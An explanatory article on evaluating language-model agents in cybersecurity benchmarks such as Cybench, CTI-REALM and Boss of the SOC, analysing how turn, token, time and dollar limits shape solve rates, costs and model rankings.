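# Benchmarks for language model agents on cybersecurity tasks under time and cost limits

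## Agents, security tasks and spending limits: the background

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions to answer. In security benchmarks, the model gets a computer, a target and a goal, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application or tracing an intruder through a company's logs, and is scored on what it achieves. A model that has found nothing after fifty commands can try fifty more, but each one takes time and costs money, so whoever runs the test has to decide when to stop it. The limit, which can be set in minutes, dollars, text or steps, affects the score. A model can fail because it lacks the skill or because the limit came too early, and a success rate alone does not show which.

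### From prompt to flag

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it submits an answer or something stops it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on such systems and found that researchers use the word loosely, some for a single model with tools and others for teams of models with planners, critics and shared memory. All of these systems run in a loop of this kind.

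The harness is the software around the model. It passes text to the model, runs the commands the model returns, keeps the history, tracks spending and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this software from the software that assigns and grades tasks, and notes that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The harness can matter more than the model. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 simulated networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 networks with one harness and 37 with another.

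Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) describes a fairly simple benchmark. The company, which runs hacking exercises for people, tested ten models on ten web challenges, ten times each. In these capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, the target holds a secret string, the flag, which an intruder can reach only by exploiting a weakness, so obtaining the flag proves the break-in.

In a typical run, the harness starts a fresh copy of the target and sends the model a prompt with the goal and three tools: a to-do list, a shell on an isolated machine, and a flag checker. The model might begin by writing a plan in the to-do list. Its next reply contains a command to show what the target exposes. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole conversation so far. Each call and the action it leads to make up one turn. Over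 the following turns, the model tests a possible weakness, reads the output and usually has to try another. When the flag appears in some output, the model still has to submit it to the checker, which immediately reports whether it is correct, and Hack The Box counts only a correct submission as a win.

### What the agents have to do

CTF challenges are the easiest to grade, because the grader only has to check whether a string matches. They are also somewhat artificial, because somebody planted the weakness for a player to find. Tasks with a known bug give the agent real software with a publicly documented vulnerability to exploit or patch. CVE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Yan describes, takes 40 critical entries from the US government's vulnerability database and accepts any of eight outcomes as a successful exploit, including an unauthorised administrator login and an altered database.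 Grading a patch requires checking both that the attack now fails and that the program still works.

Without a description of the bug, an agent working on the same program has to find the bug before exploiting it. CVE-Bench tests agents both with and without a description. For GPT-4o, now an old model, it attributes 67.5% to 80% of failures to too little exploration when the agent had no description, and 37.5% to 55% when it had one. This suggests that a good part of any budget for this kind of task goes to searching rather than exploiting.

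Defensive tasks often start from logs. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models on CTI-REALM. In this benchmark, the agent reads a report on an intrusion campaign, works out which log tables would have recorded the intruder, queries them, and writes a rule to detect the same behaviour again. The score combines five checkpoints along the way rather than depending on a captured flag, and the final detection carries 6.5 of the ten points.

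A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker or a defender works through many connected steps. The 40 networks on which Claude Sonnet 4 performed so differently under two harnesses come from one such range, MHBench. Each has 22 to 50 machines, and ten are modeled on real incidents such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. An agent there has to find its way from machine to machine before it reaches anything of value, so a limit that is generous for a single web challenge may end a range run before the agent gets that far.

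### Minutes, dollars, tokens, turns

Harnesses count a budget in one or more of four units, and each of them distorts the comparison between models in its own way.

How much an agent can do within a wall-clock limit depends on the company serving the model as well as on the model itself. When the company is busy, replies come slowly and the agent completes fewer turns in an hour. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports anecdotally that pass rates on coding benchmarks vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but Anthropic has not quantified the effect. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a limit on working time that partly corrects for such delays. Working time is clock time minus the time a run spends waiting for a connection, retrying a rejected request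 or waiting for a person's approval. It still includes the time taken by slow requests that succeed.

Measuring cost in dollars shows what a buyer spends and allows a large model that needs few turns to be compared with a small one that needs many. But the dollar cost depends on the provider's prices and, to a surprising degree, on caching. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so most of an agent's input is text it has already processed. Providers cache this repeated text and charge less for it.

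If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens over 100 turns, or about 5.05 million. The manual's sample price file lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00 per million input tokens, so this reading costs $10.10 without caching. With caching, storing tokens costs $2.50 per million and rereading them costs $0.10 per million, which brings the total down to about 75 cents. For the same work, a $2 cap would stop the agent less than halfway through without caching but would not stop it with caching.

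This problem also affects published costs. Garg and colleagues found no published price for cached reads of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so they entered those reads at zero and called the resulting costs lower bounds. Cached reads made up 81% to 82% of these runs.

A token limit removes the need for a price list, but models still differ in how many tokens they use for the same text. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, so the same log file can use up more of one model's allowance than of another's. Usage also depends on how each kind of token is counted. UK AISI's software counts all tokens equally by default, and on that count the 100-turn run above would exceed a limit of 5 million. The tester can also choose to count only output tokens or to set a weighting. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study outside security, gives each run 5 million weighted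 tokens, with output counting twice as much as fresh input and cached input a tenth as much. Under that weighting, the reading in the example uses only about 0.6 million.

Turns are easy to count and do not depend on prices or the provider's speed, but the amount of work done in a turn varies. In one turn, one model may issue a single command while another writes a script that runs thirty commands and sorts the results. A turn limit therefore favours models that do more in each step, however many tokens they use. Turn limits also differ from message limits. In UK AISI's software, a turn is one call to the model, while a message limit also counts tool outputs, so 100 messages allow only about 50 turns if each turn makes one tool call.

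Hack The Box uses a turn limit in its strictest form. An agent has 100 turns, and a run that reaches the limit ends and counts as failed, with no partial credit. The company argues that this imitates real operational limits and forces the agent to be efficient. The rule is simple, and the same for every model, but it merges failures that have little to do with each other. On the hard challenges, Hack The Box reports, agents often exhausted their turns or ran in circles. More turns might have rescued an agent that was still making progress at turn 100. They would have done nothing for the one going in circles, and both score zero. (Some benchmarks, ExploitBench among them, award points for the stage an agent reaches.)

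Testers can also combine units. *Agent in a Bottle* stops a run at 10 hours or at its token limit, whichever it reaches first, and lets the agent check how much of each remains. The machine's computing resources can still act as an undeclared limit. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with varying amounts of computing resources. Success was 6 percentage points higher when resources were unlimited than when the recommended amounts were strictly enforced. Tight limits favoured lean solutions, while loose limits favoured agents that install large packages and run heavy tests. Limits on the four units above probably have a similar effect, since a small budget of any kind rewards going straight to the most likely answer.

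### What happens at the cap

A cap is the value at which the budget runs out, and a harness can enforce it as a soft or a hard limit. With a soft limit, the harness checks the budget only between turns. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), a chip design benchmark, describes a harness that compares tokens, time and tool calls with the budget before each model call and after each tool run, but never interrupts either. A long call can therefore overshoot the cap. The overshoot is at most one step, but late steps cost more. In the uncached example above, the model's input costs a fifth of a cent on the first turn and 20 cents on the hundredth.

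A harness can enforce a time limit more strictly than a token or cost limit, because it can cancel whatever is in progress when time runs out. UK AISI's software does this, but it checks token and cost limits only when the agent calls the model. In the software's manual, UK AISI also recommends a separate timeout on each command, for example three minutes within a 15-minute limit, so that one hanging command doesn't use up all the time.

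Evaluations differ in how they grade a run that is stopped at its limit. Hack The Box counts it as a failure. UK AISI's software scores whatever state the run has reached, though the manual warns that the result will nearly always be "incorrect". The choice makes little difference for a CTF, since an agent that has not submitted the flag has nothing to grade. It matters when the task is to produce something such as a patch, because the agent may have written a working one and be rechecking it when the budget runs out. Bhadra halts an agent that is over budget and grades the design as it stands, which would give credit in such a case.

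The CTI-REALM benchmark has a published cap of 70 messages, and an agent that reaches the cap without submitting gets zero on all five checkpoints, including those it had already passed. Garg and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-flash hit this cap on 12 of its 50 tasks. With a cap of 250 messages, it hit the cap on none, and its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower score was due in sizeable part to the model being slow to finish.

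### Solve rate, repeated runs and cost

The basic measure is the solve rate at budget *b*. Take *N* tasks with *n* runs at each, and let *c* with subscripts *i* and *j* be the amount that run *j* at task *i* had consumed at the moment it succeeded, or infinity if it never did. Then

$$S(b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{ij}\le b\right]$$

where the last term is 1 if the run succeeded within *b* and 0 otherwise. Plotting *S(b)* against *b* gives the budget curve, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. A tester does not need separate experiments for each point. One set of long runs contains the whole curve up to their cap, and *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies lower caps to finished security runs in just this way. The shortcut assumes that the agent would have behaved the same under the lower cap, which is doubtful if it knows the limit and paces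 itself.

Results at several time limits are often more informative than results at a single limit. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that Yan describes, the agent gets an input that crashes a real program and has to turn it into a full exploit. Claude Mythos did this for 157 of 898 vulnerabilities in two hours and for 204 in six, a rise from 17.5% to 22.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate stopped rising within the first half hour. A table of results at two hours would not show that only Mythos benefited from the extra time.

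Success also varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Hence the repeats, and hence a second measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs at a task succeeded, the usual estimate is

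$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain no success. With 10 runs, 3 successes and *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the formula for independent tries, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives about 83%. This simpler estimate is too low on average.

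Pass@*k* has to be estimated for each task and then averaged across tasks. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average solve rate is 50% and its pass@5 is also 50%. Treating the average as the chance of success in each of five independent runs would wrongly give 97%. Since *k* runs with a cap of *b* each can spend up to *k* times *b*, pass@5 with a $1 cap per run should be compared with a single run capped at $5. For work that has to succeed every time, Anthropic recommends measuring the probability that all *k* runs succeed, which is about 42% for three runs with a 75% success rate.

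Cost per solve divides everything spent, failures included, by the number of successes:

$$\text{cost per solve}=\frac{\text{spending on all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}=\frac{\text{mean cost of a run}}{S(b)}$$

Leaving the failures out can flatter a model badly. If failed runs always go on to the cap and successful ones cost *m* on average, the formula becomes

$$m+b\cdot\frac{1-S(b)}{S(b)}$$

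If a model solves a fifth of its tasks at an average of $1 each and spends the full $5 cap on every failure, the total cost per solved task is $21, of which $20 goes to failed runs.

### How two models can swap places

In a hypothetical example, two models each attempt the same ten tasks once. Model A is quick but soon stops making progress. It solves five tasks, at costs of $0.20, $0.30, $0.40, $0.50 and $0.60, and would not solve the other five at any budget. Model B is slower but solves seven, at $0.80, $0.90, $1.20, $1.50, $1.80, $2.20 and $2.60. Failed runs continue until they reach the spending cap.

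| Cap per run | A: solve rate | B: solve rate | A: cost per solve | B: cost per solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 50% | 20% | $1.40 | $4.85 |
| $2 | 50% | 50% | $2.40 | $3.24 |
| $3 | 50% | 70% | $3.40 | $2.86 |

With a $1 spending cap, model A looks more than twice as good as model B, but with a $3 cap it is clearly behind. The ranking by cost per solve also reverses, but for a different reason. Model A solves no more tasks under the higher cap, and its failed attempts become more expensive. A limit of about 60 cents therefore suits someone using A, while letting B run longer suits someone who wants the most tasks solved. Testing both models at a single cap would not show both of these results.

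Rankings do change like this in practice, though the clearest cases lie outside security. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that the leading model changed with the token budget on all three of its benchmarks. Unfinished answers are part of the cause. On one set of science questions with a 4,096-token limit, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of questions and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. But the rankings at high budgets held even when only finished answers were scored, so truncation does not seem to be the only cause. When Bhadra raised the limit on output per call from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, GPT-5 rose from fifth of seven models to first, with 43 of 60 chip-design tasks correct instead of 28. He does not claim that the limit was the only cause, because the software that reads the models' answers had also changed between the two rounds of testing, and the hosted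 models may have changed too.

On the security benchmark CTI-REALM, Garg and colleagues found that first place passed from Kimi-K3 at a cap of 70 messages to GLM-5.3-flash at 300. This change is weaker evidence than it appears, because the winning score of 0.74 came from a run capped at 150 messages, with only the two unfinished tasks repeated at 300. When they ran all 50 tasks at 300 from the start, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.703, which would have put it third, and they treat the leading models as tied. DeepSeek-v4-flash, which ranked lower, improved by much more than the gaps between the top models, and a higher cap also let it finish 12 tasks that it had left unfinished.

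## Cybench with a clock and a dollar limit

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking tasks that testers have run under very different limits, from five turns per question to four hours per task. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took the tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. The tasks cover six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code).

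### Fifteen turns in 2024

In the original setup, the agent works at a command line on Kali Linux, which comes with security tools, and can reach the target's servers over a network. At each turn it writes some reasoning and then either a command or a final answer. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or has used 15 turns. The harness shows the model only the original prompt and the last three turns, so the cost per turn stays roughly level as the run goes on.

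Zhang and colleagues also limited input to 6,000 tokens and output to 2,000. They had to raise the output limit to 32,768 for OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, because it often returned nothing at the lower limit.

Cybench rates difficulty by first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve the challenge in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is more objective than the points organisers assign before a contest, but it does not measure typical human effort because it records only the fastest team. The Hack The Box event had 4,493 teams and Glacier had 831, so the same challenge would probably have been solved sooner at Hack The Box.

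Many of the tasks were too hard for the agents of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues also split each one into a series of questions, or subtasks. In one task, a website's files reveal a username and password, and a second flaw lets an intruder past the one-time code. The agent must first name the file that contains the credentials, then answer three questions about the second flaw, and finally give the flag. It gets five turns and a single answer for each subtask. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the last, so it scored 80% on subtask performance, which counts every question, and succeeded on subtask-guided performance, which counts only the flag. Unguided performance is the result without these questions.

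Guided and unguided runs differ in the number of turns allowed as well as in guidance. In this task, the five subtasks allow up to 25 turns in total, compared with 15 for an unguided run. GPT-4o scored 12.5% unguided and 17.5% guided, a difference of only two tasks out of 40, and the extra turns may have contributed to the rise along with the hints.

In the first results, which are now out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the eight models, solving seven tasks (17.5%) unguided. At least one model succeeded unguided on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, but none did on any task with a longer one. Agents were capped at 15 turns, so it is hard to say whether they failed the harder tasks for lack of skill or lack of turns. Zhang and colleagues lean towards lack of skill, because the models seemed to miss the insights that take experts time to find. For example, no model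 found the flaw in the one-time code without guidance.

Princeton HAL's *Cybench* leaderboard lists cost beside accuracy. By mid-2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score, 25% for $5.88, although that cost is based on a guess at the model's token price. GPT-4.5 scored 17.5% for $265.89. If these amounts cover all 40 tasks, as their size suggests, o3-mini cost about 59 cents per solved task and GPT-4.5 about $38.

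*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the strongest models now solve more than 80% of 33 Cybench challenges. But the limits were much looser than before, with three attempts at each challenge and hundreds of turns per attempt. The rise from 17.5% therefore reflects both better models and much looser limits, and the set of tasks also differs slightly.

### 40 minutes and $10, or four hours and $40

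Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, included 38 of the Cybench challenges in CAIBench, a collection of existing and new benchmarks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) describe five categories: standalone CTF challenges like Cybench's, contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time, cyber ranges, knowledge questions, and handling personal data. They combine the categories partly because knowing about security does not guarantee being able to apply that knowledge. Models scored around 70% on the knowledge questions but 20% to 40% in the attack-and-defence contests.

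Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran the Cybench part under two sets of limits. An agent had 300 turns per task in both, with 40 minutes and $10 in the first and 240 minutes and $40 in the second. Even four hours is demanding for Cybench's hardest task, which took the first human team almost 25 hours to solve.

The second setting allows six times as much time and four times as much money, but the same number of turns. The model's speed and price determine which of the three limits stops an agent first. To use all 300 turns, an agent can average at most 8 seconds and 3.3 cents per turn in the first setting, and 48 seconds and 13.3 cents in the second. The time includes running commands, so a slow scan of the target uses up the allowance even if the model is fast.

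Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agent averages 13,953 input tokens and 125 output tokens per model call. At the prices they give for Claude Opus 4.5, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, an average call costs about 7.3 cents before any caching discount. The table uses this cost for the expensive model, and its other values are hypothetical.

| Model | Time per turn | Cost per turn | Stops at, with 40 min and $10 | Stops at, with 240 min and $40 |
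| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive | 10 seconds | 7.3 cents | 137 turns (money) | 300 turns (turn limit) |
| Slow | 30 seconds | 2 cents | 80 turns (time) | 300 turns (turn limit) |
| Cheap and quick | 5 seconds | 0.5 cents | 300 turns (turn limit) | 300 turns (turn limit) |

In the longer setting, all three models reach the 300-turn limit, so the test works much like Hack The Box's, which has a limit of 100. In the shorter setting, the cheap, quick model loses no turns, while each of the others loses more than half. A cheap, quick model would therefore seem to cope better with tight limits even if it made no better use of each turn. If caching brought the expensive model's cost below 3.3 cents per turn, it would be stopped in the shorter setting by time rather than money, at 240 turns.

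This makes the published results hard to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the solve rates only in two charts, not in the text. According to the captions, the company's own model, alias1, remains effective under the tighter limits while its competitors degrade significantly, and it solves the broadest range of challenges under the looser limits. But some degradation is expected of slower or more expensive models, for the reasons in the table.

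Alias Robotics also sells alias1, through a subscription with unlimited tokens, and counts its use as practically free when calculating costs. If the harness did the same, the dollar limit never applied to alias1. The result could still be right, but it comes from the company that sells the winning model. It would be much more convincing if someone else repeated the test and published the solve rates along with which limit ended each run. Alias Robotics used the comparison to choose models for its own agent, which combines alias1 with more expensive ones.

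Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also complain that the large laboratories omit time, tokens and cost from their security results. They criticise Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for not describing the agent or its token use and costs, and note that some challenges took up to 30 trials. They say that the report on Claude Opus 4.5 lacks time limits and a cost for each solve, and that Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 uses only internal benchmarks. As competitors, they have an obvious interest in making this complaint, but buyers do need these numbers to work out what a solve would cost. Their point about the 30 trials is weaker, because repeated trials raise the score only if the laboratory reports pass@<i>k</i> instead of an average solve rate.

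### One attempt of five turns

Less than a year later, the same company chose a very small budget instead. The first model built on CT0, the company's design for compact security models, has only about 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To test it, Mayoral-Vilches went back to Cybench's subtasks, using all 40 challenges, split into 171 questions. He gave each model one attempt and at most five turns per question. The token budget was 200,000 for input and 32,000 for output, and the harness switched off extended thinking, the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. After each question, the harness revealed the right answer so that a mistake did not carry over to the rest of the challenge.

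One practical reason was that the strongest models, given hundreds of turns and three attempts, solved so many whole challenges that the test no longer separated them. Questions could also show progress by a small model that might not solve any whole challenge.

Mayoral-Vilches also argues more generally that testers should use a small budget and disclose it in full. Without a stated budget, in his view, a score measures the budget as much as the model. OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series, for example, give pass@12 estimated from 16 runs, and Anthropic's give results with extended thinking. He accepts such numbers as upper bounds for judging risk, but argues that outsiders cannot reproduce them without the turn limits, token limits and harness. A score from one short attempt is a lower bound on what the model can do, and anyone with the public tasks and a similar harness can check it cheaply.

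The floor argument works for a single model, but it doesn't make the scores a good ranking, because some models' abilities may be much further above their floors than others'. Claude Opus 5.5 looks like an example. It scored 29.2%, while Alias Robotics' largest model, alias3-max, scored 56.1% and Mistral Large 4 scored 54.4%. The much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% on Cybench's subtasks in 2024, also with five turns for each. The 2024 figure gives every challenge equal weight, while the 2026 figure gives every question equal weight, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in only 38 of the 40 challenge environments. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why a current model would fall behind one from 2024. The low score probably reflects how this model and this harness work together, or refusals, more than hacking skill.

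The way the harness extracts answers can change a model's score. Kolibri-1, an open model from the company Aleph Alpha, got 4 of the 171 questions right under Cybench's original rule for finding the answer in the model's text, and 9 when Mayoral-Vilches applied a different rule to the same transcripts. Looking into why it did so badly, he found that it ran out of turns without answering 117 questions, and that 22% of its commands exactly repeated the one before. In 41 of its 50 wrong answers, the harness had treated a passing use of the word "answer" as a submission, and 27 of these ended the question on the first turn, before the model had run any command.

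Small differences between the scores also mean little. Each of the larger models was tested in only one round, and the gap between alias3-max and Mistral Large 4 is three questions. Even if the questions were independent, chance would give each score a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

### Whether to tell the agent its limit

A harness can enforce any of these limits without telling the agent. An agent that knows its limit can pace itself, drop an approach that is taking too long, or submit what it has before time runs out. Knowing the limit helps only if the agent can judge how much it has used and how much it still needs. Two studies from 2026 tested these abilities, though not on security benchmarks.

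*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks of question answering, coding, computer use and research, removed the benchmarks' own limits, and instructed agents to work for the full length of a requested duration. Each agent ran each task at three durations, each typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's, Claude Code. In separate runs with no requested duration, the agents had to forecast how long they would take.

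| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in following a request | Actual increase in time when asked for 16 times as much | Typical error in forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It usually overran the shortest time requested for a task and stopped before the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable 5.1 and Astra on a smaller set of tasks, the gap between the two models hardly changed, so it seems to come mainly from the models.

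Following a request is also a different skill from predicting how long a task will take. Astra was by far the best at following requests but no better than Fable 5.1 at predicting task times. All three agents usually overestimated how long they would take.

An agent with good timing did not always use the time well. Of the 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, there were 14 in which the agent went to sleep after the work appeared finished and 74 in which it spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work. Nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest. This is probably less of a problem in a CTF with a flag checker, which immediately shows the agent that it has finished.

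Overruns are more of a concern, because a hard limit can cut an agent off just before it submits. Depending on the agent, 34% to 48% of runs lasted more than 5% longer than requested. The wording of the instruction may explain some of this, since it asked for a full period of work and did not set a deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested only this instruction and ran each task once per duration.

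Whether a benchmark should tell the agent its limit depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the agent is told, the score reflects pacing as well as hacking skill, which is closer to real work on a deadline. If it isn't, pacing matters less, so it is also safer to apply lower caps to finished runs. A tester who states the limit should probably also have the harness show how much is left. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, a tool that reported elapsed time made the answers almost exact. Without timestamps or other clues to the time, Sol's typical error was more than fivefold. A running total would probably matter even more for a dollar limit, since the agent would otherwise need its own prices and caching discounts to work out what it had spent.

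Even with a running total, agents are poor at judging how much more they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first let each agent work without a budget constraint. Then they replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that the task was impossible. This gave 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each model on each kind of task, and kept what the model used for estimating separate from what it used for the work.

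In BAGEN, all five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on all four kinds of task. On software repairs, the actual remaining resource use fell within the predicted range between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most repairs, 71.9%, but GPT-5.2 Instant, which solved 57.8%, gave the most reliable ranges. Forecasts in AgentTime were usually too high, but the two papers asked for different estimates. AgentTime asked before the work began how many minutes it would take, while BAGEN asked repeatedly during the work, mostly about tokens and other resources.

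The agents were also slow to flag failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Lin and colleagues still found the warnings useful. Stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They calculated this from recorded runs and did not test it live.

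Whether such a rule lowers the cost per solve depends on how often the agent succeeds. The model in the earlier example solves a fifth of its tasks at a total cost of $21 per solve. With the largest saving and the smallest loss of successes, that cost would fall to about $9. With the smallest saving and the largest loss, it would fall only to about $20, because a drop of 4.2 percentage points from 20% removes about a fifth of the solves.

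## One dollar limit for attack and defence: Cybench and Boss of the SOC

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) tested the same models on attack and defence tasks in one harness, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run. The attack tasks are 39 of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges. The defence tasks are 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a contest in which teams investigate intrusions by searching a company's logs. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks.) Splunk, which sells software for storing and searching logs, runs the contest and has published the data from its first version, BOTS v1. Each agent attempted every task three times, giving 117 runs on Cybench and 93 on BOTS v1.

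Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending produces more successes in attack, while in defence, how well an agent chooses its searches matters more than spending. The evidence for the attack claim is fairly good, at least on these tasks, but the defence claim rests on one old dataset and on budget comparisons that are weaker than they look.

### How the defensive questions work

BOTS v1 covers two incidents, a defaced website and an infection with the Cerber ransomware. A typical answer is a single fact, such as the IP address from which the attackers scanned the website. An agent can earn up to 10,300 points by answering all 31 questions correctly, and it loses some points if it takes a hint.

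The share of points can differ quite a lot from the share of correct answers, because a few high-value questions can change the score substantially. GPT-5.5 answered 90.3% of the questions correctly but earned only 81.0% of the points. In an average pass through the questions, it lost 205 points to hints and 1,750 to wrong answers. It got three questions wrong per pass, so it lost about 580 points per mistake, while the average question is worth only 332.

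Twenty-three of the 31 questions depend on facts from earlier ones, and for these the harness puts the earlier questions and answers into the prompt. An agent that failed to find the attackers' address still learns it in time for the next question. Kassianik and colleagues accept that this tests following up a partly solved case, which is easier than reconstructing an attack from nothing. It probably also makes the work cheaper. (By contrast, *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) describes a planned benchmark, SOC-bench, in which one defensive task can depend on the results of another.)

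Investigators also pay for information from outside the company. Agents in the defensive test could search the web through Brave and look up domain registrations through WhoisXML API, and Kassianik and colleagues added the fees for both to the cost of tokens. These fees were a material part of the total for several models. Leaving them out would make an agent that looks up every address it comes across seem cheaper than it is. Searches of the Splunk logs seem to carry no charge, although a real company pays for the computing they use, so an agent that searches wastefully would cost more at work than in the test.

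### Different leaders in attack and defence

GPT-5.5 did best on Cybench, solving 110 of 117 runs (94.0%). Claude Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% in a run from June. On BOTS v1, which tests defence, Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, earning 93.9% of the points compared with 81.0%. Some models did about equally well on both benchmarks, including Kimi K3, with 86.3% on Cybench and 87.1% on BOTS v1.

Opus 4.8 also used the fewest tool calls on BOTS v1, with 603 over 93 runs, or between six and seven per run. GPT-5.5 made 1,481, and DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 while earning 73.0% of the points. On Cybench, most models had nearly all their successes within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800.

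Thirty-one questions are too few to measure such differences precisely. Kassianik and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the set of questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores for each sample. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 on defence by 12.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.9 to 27.4, so the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

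### Finished runs under an 80-cent cap

To measure the effect of the budget, Kassianik and colleagues applied a lower cap to finished runs. They added up the spending call by call and marked a run as failed once the total passed $0.80. For example, a run in which the agent found a flag after spending $1.10 would pass under the original cap but fail under the lower one. The total covers model calls on Cybench, and on BOTS v1 it also includes fees for outside look-ups.

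The replay compares each run with itself, so a change in the model, the date or the provider's service cannot explain the gain. It assumes that the agents would have taken the same steps under the lower cap, which is probably true because they did not know their budget. The result may not hold for agents that know their limit.

| Model | Cybench: $0.80 cap → full run | Gain in points (95% interval) | BOTS v1: $0.80 cap → full run | Gain in points (95% interval) |
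| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 73.8% → 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

DeepSeek v4 Pro's results can't be used to measure the effect in attack, because its Cybench runs already had a cap of $0.75, so a cap of $0.80 could hardly lower them. Of the other three models, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained more in attack than in defence, while GPT-5.5 gained more in defence.

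Much of the contrast between attack and defence also comes from how much each model had left to gain. At 80 cents, Opus 4.8 had earned 91.3% of the defensive points, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points more, compared with 44.4 on Cybench. With the extra money, it gained 42% of what was left in attack and 30% in defence. For GPT-5.5 the shares are nearly equal, at about 30% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a sharp contrast on this measure, with 43% in attack and nothing in defence.

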